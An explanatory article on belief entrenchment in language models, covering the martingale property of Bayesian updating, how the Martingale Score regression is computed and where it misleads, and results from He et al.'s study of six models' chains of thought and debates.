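# Entrenchment and extremization of beliefs in language models

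## Beliefs, evidence and the rule that updates should not be predictable

Belief entrenchment is a tendency for the probabilities in a language model's answers to move further in the direction they first leaned as the model reasons. Extremization is broader and includes any movement of a probability away from 0.5. Researchers disagree about how common entrenchment is, partly because a good reasoner's beliefs also become more extreme. The methods for distinguishing entrenchment from good reasoning come from Bayesian statistics and experimental economics, where researchers have studied how people change their minds for decades.

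In an invented example, a user asks a model whether a city will open its new tram line by the end of next year. The model first puts the chance at about 0.70, since work has begun and the money is in place. It raises the figure to 0.80 after a paragraph on the contractor's good record, and to 0.90 because the mayor faces an election and has every reason to hurry. It then mentions delays on similar projects but dismisses them as a problem of larger schemes. The reply ends at 0.97, although the user has supplied no new facts.

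He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, open with a similar example and explain why a single transcript proves little. The tram line may well open on time, and if the contractor's record and the election are good evidence, the figure should have risen. The pattern is suspicious only if, across hundreds of replies on unrelated questions, the estimate keeps ending up more extreme on the side where it started. He and colleagues report that this happened in most of the conditions they tested. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, applied a version of the same test, corrected for measurement noise, to models planning laboratory experiments and found that these models instead gave new data too much weight. Both results rely on a simple property of Bayesian belief that is easy to misread.

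### What counts as a belief

In the Bayesian tradition, a belief is a number between 0 and 1. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Bayesianism* gives the example of Mary, who assigns some probability to the racehorse Seabiscuit winning. A 1 would mean that she is certain the horse will win, and a 0 that she rules it out. For language models, He and colleagues leave aside whether a model can hold beliefs as a person does. They use the word to mean the confidence a reader would take from the model's text, which they measure by having a second model, the judge, read the text and assign a number. In this sense, a model's belief is the probability that the model expresses, or that a reader infers from its output, that a statement is true.

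The prior is the belief before a stretch of reasoning or a piece of evidence, the posterior is the belief after it, and the update is the posterior minus the prior. The terms are relative, so the posterior after one paragraph is the prior for the next. Much of the research concerns chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a question step by step before answering. He et al. take the belief at the start of that text as the prior and the belief at the end as the posterior.

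Bayesian standards are somewhat awkward to apply to a chain of thought. An ideal Bayesian already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs, so she would learn nothing from thinking, while real reasoners learn by noticing considerations they had overlooked. The standard still makes sense for real reasoners, because someone who already knows that after an hour's thought she will assign a claim a probability of 0.97 has no good reason to assign it 0.70 now.

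A source is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the statements it judges are true. For example, 70% of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 0.70 should be true. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions, where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A belief of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the statement is true and 0.49 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 to every question gives a score of 0.25.

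Entrenchment is related to confirmation bias and sycophancy. In psychology, confirmation bias is a person's tendency to look for, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour what she already believes. It is one possible cause of entrenchment. To detect it, an experimenter needs a reliable measure of the person's earlier belief and a standard for what the evidence warranted, but He and colleagues note that the psychological measures have low reliability. They therefore define entrenchment statistically, over many updates, regardless of what caused them. Sycophancy is a lean towards the user's opinion. It is hard to separate from entrenchment when the user shares the model's initial view, because both then move the model in the same direction. If the user disagrees, sycophancy moves the model away from its prior.

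Refusing to update is different from entrenchment as He and colleagues define it, because a belief that stays where it is does not drift in any direction. The stubborn person who refuses to be shown wrong, their introductory example of entrenchment, therefore does not fit their own definition. Refusing to update is also quite common in people. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of people working with an AI system, found that two-thirds of belief reports did not move at all and only 23.6% moved by five percentage points or more. The apparent general habit of cautious updating in the pooled data came partly from combining reports that did not move with reports that moved a good deal.

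### Why the average update is zero

Bayes' rule gives the posterior for a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the prior probability that the tram line opens on time is 0.70, and a site engineer predicts whether it will. She is right 80% of the time, both when the line is going to open on time and when it is going to be late. The prior is equivalent to odds of 7 to 3. She is four times as likely to say "on time" if the line will open on time as she is if it will be late (0.80 against 0.20), so hearing "on time" multiplies the odds by four, giving 28 to 3, or a posterior of 0.903. Hearing "late" divides the odds by four, giving 7 to 12, or a posterior of 0.368.

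How likely is each verdict? She will say "on time" correctly with probability 0.70 × 0.80 and wrongly with probability 0.30 × 0.20, which makes 0.62 in all. That leaves 0.38 for "late". The average posterior is then

0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.70

which is the prior. The possible rise of 0.203 and the possible fall of 0.332, each weighted by its chance, come to 0.126 and cancel.

This holds for any numbers. The chance of a piece of evidence multiplied by the posterior after it, P(E) × P(H | E), is simply the probability that H is true and E turns up. Add this over every piece of evidence that could turn up, and the total is the probability that H is true, P(H). So the expected posterior equals the prior, and the expected update is zero:

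E[update | prior = p] = 0, for every p between 0 and 1

The rule that an agent's expected future belief should equal its current belief is called the martingale property, or conservation of expected evidence. In statistics, a martingale is a sequence whose expected next value is its present value. Akke and colleagues explain that an agent that expected its best guess to rise would already have raised it. They add that the size of an update can still be predictable. For example, an agent that has already observed most of the possibilities can expect its next update to be small.

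Under Bayes' rule, the direction of an update can be predictable, as long as the more frequent moves are also smaller. In the tram example, the belief rises 62% of the time, but the rises are smaller than the falls. Both papers usually put the rule informally, saying that the *direction* of an update should be unpredictable, which is wrong if taken literally. A researcher who only counted how often beliefs moved towards their initial leaning would find entrenchment even in a perfect Bayesian. He and colleagues avoid this mistake because their score is the slope of a line fitted to the full updates, including their sizes. They tried a regression on direction alone and dropped it because its results looked random.

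Researchers had applied the property to language models before. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) used it to test whether models learn from the examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would. Here the property requires a model's prediction for the next item in a series to match its prediction for an item several places later, averaged over the model's own guesses for the items in between. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), the property requires the model's expected future prediction, given all the answers it has produced so far, to equal its present prediction. If this holds, the predictions converge to a limit.

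These conditions are stricter than the one above. In a full martingale, the expected update is zero given the entire history of beliefs, whereas E[update | prior] = 0 takes only the latest belief into account. A model whose belief reliably fell after two rises in a row could satisfy E[update | prior] = 0 without its beliefs forming a martingale.

### Growing more extreme is normal

A prior of 0.70 is 0.20 away from 0.5. After the engineer's verdict, the distance is 0.403 with probability 0.62 or 0.132 with probability 0.38, which averages 0.30. The average belief is still 0.70, but the average distance from 0.5 has grown by half. Extremization is therefore not a fault in itself, and an evaluation that counted every move towards 0 or 1 as overconfidence would penalise learning.

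All of that increase comes from the cases where the belief crosses 0.5. If the engineer were right only 60% of the time, the posterior would be 0.778 or 0.609, both above 0.5, and the average distance from 0.5 would still be exactly 0.20. On average, a correct Bayesian's belief moves further from 0.5 only when the evidence is strong enough that it might push the belief across 0.5. Over a large batch of questions that all start at 0.70, evidence as good as the original engineer's should leave many answers near 0.90 and more than a third below 0.5. If nearly every answer rose and hardly any fell below 0.5, the pattern would be hard to explain as learning from evidence.

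Economists have a related measure that does not depend on whether a belief crosses 0.5. According to *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a Bayesian who changes her beliefs must on average become correspondingly more certain. She will rarely change her beliefs a lot and remain unsure, or become very confident with little movement. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) derives from the martingale property that expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever process generates the evidence.

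Uncertainty can be measured as p × (1 − p), which is also the expected Brier score of a calibrated belief p. In the tram example, it is 0.21 before the verdict and averages 0.143 afterwards, a fall of 0.067. Movement, measured as the square of the update, also averages 0.067. Excess movement is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. It is zero on average for a Bayesian and positive for someone whose beliefs move more than their gain in certainty justifies.

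### Obeying the rule without learning anything

The martingale property is necessary for correct Bayesian updating but far from sufficient, as a few other ways of treating the engineer's verdict show. Every reasoner in the table starts at the correct probability, 0.70.

| Reasoner | After "on time" | After "late" | Average posterior | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Bayesian | 0.903 | 0.368 | 0.70 | 0.143 |
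| Never updates | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| Ignores unwelcome verdicts | 0.903 | 0.70 | 0.826 | 0.184 |
| Forgets the prior | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.572 | 0.160 |
| Ignores the verdict and draws lots | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 0.70 | 0.420 |

The reasoner who ignores unwelcome verdicts is entrenched, and her average update is +0.126. If she had started at 0.30, leaning towards "late", the same habit would have given −0.126, so her prior predicts the direction of her average update. The reasoner who forgets the prior and repeats the engineer's reliability does the opposite and overreacts, so high priors fall on average and low ones rise.

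The last reasoner jumps to 1 with a chance of 0.70 and to 0 with a chance of 0.30, whatever the engineer says. Her average update is zero, but her Brier score is twice as bad as if she had done nothing. The two reasoners who break the rule are both more accurate than the two who obey it without learning. The property can reveal one particular fault, but it doesn't give a general ranking of reasoners. A score near zero is compatible with good updating, no updating, or noise.

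A belief that is never revised can be more accurate than one that is updated badly. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) had three language models play card and board games with hidden information and compared their stated beliefs with the correct posterior. Of the 14 combinations of model and game that the study could measure, the stated beliefs were closer to the posterior than a uniform guess in nine, but in 13 they were further from it than a belief fixed at the deal and never revised. Some of the fixed belief's advantage comes from each player's first decision, when play has revealed least. On later decisions alone, the models' beliefs were about as far from the posterior as the fixed belief.

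### What Molavi proves

He et al. call the martingale property "the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality" and cite the economist Pooya Molavi for it. Molavi's result is narrower, and in one respect it supports the opposite conclusion.

In *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, which He and colleagues cite as *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) considers an observer who knows everyone's prior and the complete distribution of their posteriors, but not what evidence they expected to see. Molavi proves that such an observer can almost never rule out that people are following Bayes' rule. When a question has finitely many answers, the observer can rule it out only if a posterior puts weight on an answer to which the prior gave probability zero. On a yes-or-no question with a prior strictly between 0 and 1, every pattern of posteriors is therefore consistent with Bayes' rule.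 *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) summarises the theorem in the same way, in terms of the average posterior.

In his example, everyone starts at 0.5. A quarter of the people rise to 0.8 and the rest become certain, so the average posterior is 0.95 and nobody has moved down. This is consistent with Bayes' rule if people believed that a third kind of signal was possible, one that would have refuted the statement. For example, they could have assigned a probability of 0.4375 to that signal, 0.3125 to the signal leading to 0.8, and 0.25 to the signal leading to certainty. Their expected posterior was then 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.4375 × 0 = 0.5, the same as their prior. The refuting signal never arrives, so everyone updated correctly on the signal they received but was wrong about which signals they could receive.

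The martingale property therefore holds under the reasoner's own beliefs. It holds in the data only if her beliefs about the evidence are correct, and Molavi says that the property characterises Bayesian updating only under that assumption. The assumption is reasonable in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls the signals and can announce how reliable they are, but it is a much stronger assumption for a model reasoning about next year's news.

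*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) states the condition more simply. It is enough for the prior to contain a grain of the average posterior, meaning that the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and something else. In the example, the prior of 0.5 is a mixture of the average posterior, 0.95, and 0, with weights of about 0.53 and 0.47. When the reasoner's model of the evidence is correct, the condition becomes the stricter martingale property.

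For language models, this leaves two explanations of predictable drift. The model may be mishandling evidence, or it may be combining evidence properly but with a false expectation of what would turn up. It might assume, for example, that any serious objection would have come to light by the end of the chain of thought. A badly calibrated first guess can have a similar effect. Which explanation is right matters to someone trying to repair the model, but much less to someone relying on its answer. Molavi shows that his result holds even when the prior matches the true frequency, so his prior of 0.5 could apply to a set of statements of which half are false. His Bayesians would combine the evidence properly and still end at 0.8 or higher on every statement, including the false ones.

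### Predictable to whom?

Someone else may be able to predict a reasoner's update without any fault on her part. If the tram line is going to open on time, the engineer will say so with probability 0.80, and her average posterior will be 0.80 instead of 0.70. Anyone who knows the outcome can foresee that rise. Someone who merely disagrees with her can also predict a rise. An observer who puts the chance of an on-time opening at 0.90 thinks the engineer will say "on time" with probability 0.74, and so expects the reasoner to move from 0.70 to 0.76 on average.

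Agranov and Detkova (2025), in *How We Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested whether people think this way. They asked participants to predict how another person's beliefs about factual statements, some of them politically charged, would change in response to new information. When the other person had the same prior as the participant, participants expected no shift on average, however accurate the information was. When the priors differed, participants expected the information to move the other person closer to the participant's view, as the theory predicts, but the accuracy of the source affected their predictions less than it should have.

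The same gap between inside and outside views appears with Molavi's Bayesians, who reason from a wrong model. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024) explains that such a Bayesian expects her own beliefs to obey the martingale property, because she does not question her model. An outsider who starts from the same prior but correctly uses all the information expects her beliefs to violate it. An evaluator who compares a language model's first and last answers over hundreds of questions is in the outsider's position.

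The philosopher Kevin Dorst has raised a harder case, about political polarization, in which the reasoner can predict his own drift. Nathan has no political opinions but is about to form some. He is 0.5 confident that abortion is wrong and 0.5 confident that guns increase safety, and he sees no connection between the two claims. He is therefore also 0.5 confident that the claims match, meaning that both are true or both are false. But he knows that nearly everyone who becomes political ends up accepting both claims or rejecting both. Suppose he sees at least a 40% chance of becoming at least 0.7 confident that both are true, and the same chance of becoming that confident that both are false. In either case he will be at least 0.7 confident that the claims match. His expected future confidence that they match is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so he can predict that it will rise, on average,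 from its present 0.5.

An obvious objection is that Nathan should have seen a connection from the start. If one party turns out to be right about abortion, perhaps it is the more trustworthy party and is right about guns too. Dorst has a general version of the argument to meet this. It allows any starting beliefs and any degree of connection, and it needs two premises: Nathan expects his later opinions on the two issues to go together, and he does not expect to come to see the issues themselves as less connected than he sees them now. The two cannot both hold for a reasoner who obeys the martingale property, because of an identity about covariance, the usual measure of how far two things vary together:

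covariance now = expected covariance later + covariance of the later opinions

If the last term is positive, the expected covariance later has to be smaller than the covariance now, which the second premise denies.

Dorst thinks the second premise is obviously right, but a defender of standard Bayesianism can dispute it. Suppose Nathan is sure that one of the two parties is reliable, meaning it is correct on each issue with probability 0.9, independently of the others, but he has no idea which party it is. His credence is still 0.5 in the claim about abortion and 0.5 in the claim about guns, but his credence that the claims are both true or both false is already 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. When he finds out which party is reliable, he moves to 0.9 on both claims or to 0.1 on both, and his credence that they are both true or both false stays at 0.82. He now treats the two issues as independent, because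 they were correlated only through his uncertainty about which party to trust. Nothing about these updates is bizarre, and they satisfy the martingale property throughout.

The reply requires someone with no political opinions to assign a probability of 0.82, before reading anything, to the claim that the positions on abortion and gun policy are either both true or both false. Few people are like that. The argument doesn't prove that no Bayesian could become polarized in a foreseeable way, because it depends on a premise that can fail, but it looks right as a description of how people actually come by their politics. Molavi's theorem doesn't help Nathan, because he expects his own beliefs to drift and a Bayesian with a mistaken model does not.

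Dorst holds that reasoners who meet the usual standards of rationality will break the martingale property exactly when they are rationally unsure what the rational opinion is, so he does not conclude that Nathan is irrational. Those standards include being able to expect to do better by taking in information than by ignoring it. The third reasoner in the table shows how this could work. She knows how to interpret an "on time" but not a "late". After an "on time" she acts on the right probability, and after a "late" she acts as she would have without hearing it, so listening to the engineer never leaves her worse off in expectation. Her Brier score improves from 0.210 to 0.184 even though her drift is entirely predictable.

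On the orthodox view, she has no excuse. If she knows how reliable the engineer is, hearing anything other than "on time" is evidence, and she should lower her credence to 0.368. Dorst's defence applies only when that knowledge is unavailable, so that a reasoner cannot tell whether she has met a weak argument or failed to follow a strong one. A language model working through an unfamiliar question could conceivably be in that position, but it would still be less accurate than a model that knew how to interpret "late", with an error of 0.184 rather than 0.143.

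## How the Martingale Score is calculated

The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of the straight line that best fits a plot of a reasoner's belief updates against her priors. If her expected update is zero at every prior, the points will scatter around a flat line. Researchers can calculate M without knowing the correct answers, because it compares a model's later beliefs only with its earlier ones. They can therefore apply it to questions that have not resolved yet and to matters of opinion that never will.

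### From a reply to a list of beliefs

He and colleagues start with a question that has two possible answers, such as whether an event will happen by a given date or whether a conference will accept a paper. They count one answer as "yes" and express each belief as the probability of that answer. They tell the model under study to think step by step and leave an empty line between steps, so each paragraph of its reply is one step.

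A judge model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the question and the full list of steps and writes a belief next to each one. It is told to give the probability it would assign, as an independent observer, after reading that step and all the earlier ones. The list starts with a blank entry, where the judge records its belief before any reasoning. A reply with six steps yields seven beliefs, which make six pairs of a prior and an update.

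The figures are thus the judge's own opinions after reading the text, which may or may not have persuaded it. A confident paragraph with a weak argument might barely change the judge's rating. The belief in the blank entry comes from the judge, not the model under study. Suppose the judge puts the chance at 0.50 from the question alone, and the tram reply opens by putting it at 0.70. If the judge accepts the reply's figure, the first update is +0.20, although the model's belief has not changed. The judge also sees the later steps while rating the earlier ones, and its ratings contain some random variation. Both can distort the score.

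He and colleagues could instead have asked the model for its own probabilities, or calculated them from the probabilities it gives to different words. They decided against both partly because models are poorly calibrated, which they say makes such figures an unreliable measure of how strongly a model believes something. But poor calibration means that the figures do not match actual outcomes, and a model could report its beliefs perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Their better reason is that people who use a model read its text, so a reader's estimate is closer to what they will take from it.

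To check the judge, GPT-4o, the researchers had three other models and two people rate some of the same material. The three models' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78. The two people rated about 20 problems each, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. Two judges' ratings can correlate highly even if one judge is consistently milder. This doesn't change the slope if the milder judge moves every belief towards 0.5 by the same proportion, because the priors and the updates shrink together.

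He and colleagues define the prior and the posterior over the whole reasoning, but they state in the caption to their main results that the scores measure entrenchment per reasoning step. These two versions of the score can give very different numbers for the same reply.

### Fitting the line

The regression treats each update as a straight-line function of the prior plus an error:

update = b0 + M × prior + error

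Least squares picks the b0 and M that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For the slope, this gives

M = Σ (update − average update) × (prior − average prior) / Σ (prior − average prior)²

where Σ means adding up over all the pairs. The top of the fraction is positive when above-average priors tend to go with above-average updates. An M of 0.10 means that if one prior is 0.10 higher than another, its update will on average be 0.01 higher. He and colleagues read a positive M as entrenchment, and Akke and colleagues read a negative one as overreaction.

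Here are six invented pairs, with an average prior of 0.50 and an average update of zero.

| Prior | Update | Prior − 0.50 | Update × (prior − 0.50) | (Prior − 0.50)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | +0.02 | −0.20 | −0.004 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | +0.06 | +0.20 | 0.012 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | +0.01 | +0.30 | 0.003 | 0.09 |
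| **Sum** | 0 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.28 |

The slope, M, is 0.028 / 0.28 = 0.10. The intercept, b0, is the average update minus M times the average prior, or 0 − 0.10 × 0.50 = −0.05. The positive slope describes the batch as a whole, since four of the six beliefs moved further from 0.5 and two moved closer to it.

Six pairs are too few to tell whether this slope reflects more than chance. A t-test divides the slope by its standard error, an estimate of how much the slope would vary by chance from one sample to another. Here the standard error is 0.065 and the ratio is 1.5, but with six pairs the ratio must be about 2.8 to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05, which He and colleagues also use. Twelve pairs with the same pattern would give a ratio of 2.4, which is just enough to reach the threshold at that sample size.

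The standard t-test assumes that updates have the same spread at every prior, as do He and colleagues in their appendix. This assumption cannot hold over the whole range of beliefs from 0 to 1. A Bayesian's squared update equals, on average, the fall in p × (1 − p), so it can average at most 0.25 at a prior of 0.5 and at most 0.0475 at a prior of 0.95. The slope is still a fair estimate, but its p-value may be inaccurate, and a standard error that allows for unequal spread would be safer.

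### Why the slope should be zero

With an unlimited number of pairs, the slope would be the covariance of update and prior divided by the variance of the prior. He and colleagues show in a few lines that the martingale property makes the covariance zero. The property states that the average update is zero among all the cases with the same prior. Averaging over the different priors then gives

E[update] = 0

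At any one prior, multiplying the updates by that prior leaves their average at zero, so it is also true that

E[update × prior] = 0

The covariance is the second quantity minus the product of E[update] and E[prior]:

Cov(update, prior) = 0 − 0 × E[prior] = 0

The slope is therefore zero, as long as the priors are not all the same. The estimate from a finite sample will differ from zero by chance, but it gets closer to zero as the number of questions grows.

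He et al. also prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero. This holds if each reply contributes only one pair. If a reply contributes several, a chance rise at one step also raises the prior for the next, which pushes the estimated slope slightly below zero. The effect is small with hundreds of replies.

The proof derives a zero slope from the martingale property, so a slope that differs clearly from zero shows that the property fails in the data. Concluding that the model is breaking Bayes' rule also requires Molavi's condition that the reasoner has correct beliefs about which evidence will turn up.

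An M of zero does not show that a model satisfies the martingale property. The property requires the fitted line to be flat and to lie at zero, but M measures only its slope. If a model adds 0.05 to every belief, the line has an intercept of 0.05 and a slope of zero, so M is zero even though the updates are completely predictable. M also misses patterns where updates increase over part of the range of prior beliefs and decrease by as much over the rest, for example when beliefs near 0.5 tend to rise and those near 0 and 1 don't change.

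### Why use the slope?

In their introduction, He and colleagues describe the measure as the goodness of fit of a regression, which would normally mean R², the share of the variation in the updates that the line accounts for. They chose the slope instead because R² also depends on how much the updates vary for reasons unrelated to the prior.

Suppose the model in the six-pair example had come across more striking considerations, which added 0.10 to its updates at priors of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 and subtracted 0.20 from those at 0.30 and 0.70. These changes are uncorrelated with the prior, so M is still 0.10, but R² falls from 0.37 to less than 0.04. A ranking by R² would make the model look far less entrenched only because it had more to react to. R² also has no sign, so it can't distinguish entrenchment from overreaction. He and colleagues were also right to drop the regression on direction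 alone, which would indicate entrenchment even in a correct Bayesian.

### The pivot

The fitted line predicts no update at one particular prior, the pivot:

pivot = −b0 / M

If M is positive, beliefs above the pivot tend to rise and beliefs below it tend to fall. In the table, M is 0.10 and b0 is −0.05, so the pivot is 0.5 and beliefs on both sides become more extreme.

If every update in the table were 0.03 higher, the slope would still be 0.10, but b0 would become −0.02 and the pivot would move to 0.2. The line would then predict that a belief of 0.40 rises to 0.42, towards 0.5 and against the model's initial leaning. The same goes for every belief between 0.2 and 0.5. If most of a sample's priors lay in that range, M would be positive even though the typical belief was becoming less extreme.

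A positive M shows only that higher beliefs rise more than lower ones, or fall less. It therefore doesn't prove extremization, or even entrenchment as He and colleagues define it in words, which is a tendency to update in favour of one's existing leanings. The intercept is also needed to tell which beliefs are moving away from 0.5, but He and colleagues' table of results lists slopes without intercepts.

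Excess movement, the economists' measure, avoids this problem by fixing the pivot at 0.5. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* shows that for a single update it simplifies to

(2 × prior − 1) × (prior − posterior)

which is positive when a belief moves towards 0.5 and negative when it moves away. For the move from 0.40 to 0.42 it is (−0.20) × (−0.02) = +0.004. On a sample with priors mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, excess movement would thus indicate overreaction while M indicated entrenchment.

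The same paper explains that so many tests are possible because, under the martingale property, one can multiply each update by any quantity known beforehand and the products will still average zero. Different quantities detect different faults. For example, a researcher who suspects that people are drawn to a belief other than 0.5 can test for movement towards it, but needs to know what the possible answers mean to those people.

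A researcher can also fix the pivot of M at 0.5 by entering every pair twice, once with the probability of "yes" and once with the probability of "no". The average prior is then exactly 0.5 and the average update exactly zero, whatever probabilities the model gives. A general drift towards "yes" can no longer shift the pivot, and a positive slope means that, on balance, beliefs moved away from 0.5.

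Akke and colleagues' data have a similar structure without any doubling. Their models assign a probability to each option for a component of an experiment, such as each of 20 amino acids for one site in a protein. The 20 probabilities always add up to 1, so the average prior is 0.05, the average update is zero, and a line fitted to that site has its pivot at 0.05. Excess movement and the numerator of the slope formula therefore contain the same sum with opposite signs. Akke and colleagues report both excess movement and the slope, but before any correction for noise the two must agree on whether a model overreacts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

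### Small slopes over many steps

An M of 0.067 per step sounds negligible. It is about what GPT-4o scored when reasoning about opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post views and invite others to argue against them. If the same line applies at every step, each step multiplies the expected distance from the pivot by 1 + M:

expected distance after n steps = (1 + M)ⁿ × starting distance

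With a pivot of 0.5, a belief of 0.60 starts 0.10 above the pivot. Ten steps multiply this distance by 1.067¹⁰, or 1.91, so the belief reaches about 0.69. He and colleagues also warn that the bias may add up over a full reply. Ten steps would be a long reply in their data, though, since the largest batch they used to compare judges averaged 6.5 beliefs per problem. After six steps, the belief would be at 0.65.

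By this extrapolation, a belief of 0.80 would reach 1.07 after ten steps. That is impossible, so the drift must weaken as beliefs approach 0 or 1, or later in a reply. The formula is a rough guide for moderate beliefs and short replies.

The score also depends heavily on where one step ends and the next begins. If the model had written the same ten-step reply as five long paragraphs instead of ten short ones, with the same overall drift, M would be 0.138 per step. If the researcher compared only the first belief with the last, M would be 0.91. A model that writes long paragraphs can therefore score higher than one that writes short ones, even if readers of both end up equally far from where they began.

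### Different faults with the same score

A positive M does not show what the model is doing wrong. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* distinguishes four simple faults: giving too much or too little weight to the prior, and giving too much or too little weight to the new evidence. These weights are easiest to define in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because Bayes' rule then becomes addition. The log-odds after the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus a term for the strength of the evidence. A faulty reasoner multiplies one of these two terms by a factor other than 1.

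In the earlier example, the prior is 0.70 and the engineer is right 80% of the time, so her verdict should multiply or divide the odds by 4. Someone who gives the verdict half its proper weight in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by 2, the square root of 4, and someone who gives it double weight multiplies or divides them by 16. The table shows the results when the engineer's verdicts occur at their true frequencies. The calculation of M assumes that half of the questions start at 0.70 and the other half at 0.30, where the results are mirrored.

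| Reasoner | After "on time" | After "late" | Average posterior | M | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Bayesian | 0.903 | 0.368 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Prior × 1.2 | 0.917 | 0.409 | 0.724 | +0.12 | 0.143 |
| Evidence × 0.5 | 0.824 | 0.538 | 0.715 | +0.08 | 0.158 |
| Evidence × 0.1 | 0.728 | 0.670 | 0.706 | +0.03 | 0.196 |
| Evidence ignored | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.210 |
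| Prior × 0.5 | 0.859 | 0.276 | 0.638 | −0.31 | 0.147 |
| Evidence × 2 | 0.974 | 0.127 | 0.652 | −0.24 | 0.168 |

Giving too much weight to the prior and giving too little to the evidence both make M positive, and the two errors can produce the same score. For example, multiplying the prior's log-odds by about 1.13 gives the same average posterior as halving the weight of the evidence. The reasoner who halves the evidence moves much less than the other, but an observer has to know how far a correct Bayesian would have moved to notice this. An observer can know that when the evidence comes from an engineer of known reliability, but not when it is a paragraph about the mayor's election prospects, because nobody knows the correct size of that update.

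In the table, a higher score indicates weaker responsiveness to new information, as He et al. write, only while the weight on the evidence is at least 0.5. M rises from zero to 0.08 as the weight falls from 1 to 0.5. It then falls back towards zero, because a reasoner who hardly changes their beliefs has hardly any updates to predict. A reasoner who ignores the evidence completely scores zero, the same as one who updates perfectly. A model whose score falls after retraining may therefore have started to weigh evidence properly, or it may have started to ignore it.

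The size of M also depends on how confident the priors are. A reasoner who receives no evidence but multiplies her log-odds by 1.2 anyway moves from 0.70 to 0.734, but from 0.99 only to 0.996, because a probability cannot exceed 1. M is 0.17 if her priors are split between 0.30 and 0.70, but 0.012 if they are split between 0.01 and 0.99, even though she makes the same error in both cases. A difference in M between two subjects may therefore reflect only how confident the model's priors were.

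After a single verdict, the reasoner who overweights her prior has the highest M in the table, but her Brier score is almost the same as the correct Bayesian's. The error grows if she overweights her prior at every step. Ten steps without any evidence would multiply her log-odds by 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2, and raise her probability from 0.70 to 0.995. According to *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, underweighting the evidence over a long series of signals leaves people less certain than they should be, while a strong enough tendency to overweight the prior leaves them overconfident.

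## What the first study found in chains of thought and debates

He et al. calculated the Martingale Score for 108 combinations of model, type of question, reasoning method and instructions. The score was positive in 92 of them, including 51 of the 54 in which a model reasoned alone. Those 51 are the main evidence that language models entrench their beliefs. The pattern was much less regular when two copies of a model debated each other. Several of the paper's summaries do not match its table of results.

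### The questions and the instructions

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. They answered three types of question. The first type was forecasting questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Polymarket, a betting market, about events that the models could not have read about in training. The second was matters of opinion from r/ChangeMyView. In the third, the model decided whether a paper should be accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It played the role of area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the other reviews.

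He and colleagues say they chose areas where new evidence could change a reasoner's mind, but no new evidence arrived during the tests, and the models could not look anything up. In the paper reviews, the prompt presents the information about the submission, including the referees' criticisms, in one block and then asks for a decision. The criticisms might have served as evidence if they had arrived one at a time. Instead, they are already part of the prior, and the updates come from the model's own commentary on them. The paper acknowledges that its results concern only internal reasoning. They cannot show whether a model would resist a fact it had not seen before.

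Each model was tested with no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question) and with two different ones. A "critical thinking" prompt told the model to consider that it might be wrong and to be very cautious about reinforcing its existing beliefs. A "prior-conforming" prompt told it to give only arguments for its existing belief, without even hinting at the opposite view. The prior-conforming prompt is a deliberate worst case and also a check on the score, since a measure of entrenchment should rise when the model is told to entrench its belief.

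### Chains of thought

All six models had positive scores on all three types of question when they reasoned alone with no system prompt. An asterisk marks a score that differs from zero at p < 0.05.

| Model, no system prompt | Forecasts, alone | Forecasts, debate | Opinions, alone | Opinions, debate | Paper reviews, alone | Paper reviews, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.002 | −0.044 | +0.067* | +0.094 | +0.073* | +0.189* |
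| DeepSeek R1 | +0.021* | +0.056 | +0.050* | +0.085 | +0.068* | +0.037 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.034* | −0.093 | +0.116* | +0.074 | +0.103* | +0.134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.076* | −0.020 | +0.121* | +0.097 | +0.101* | +0.088 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.035* | +0.008 | +0.142* | +0.090 | +0.089* | +0.117 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.018* | +0.010 | +0.104* | +0.110* | +0.082* | +0.175* |

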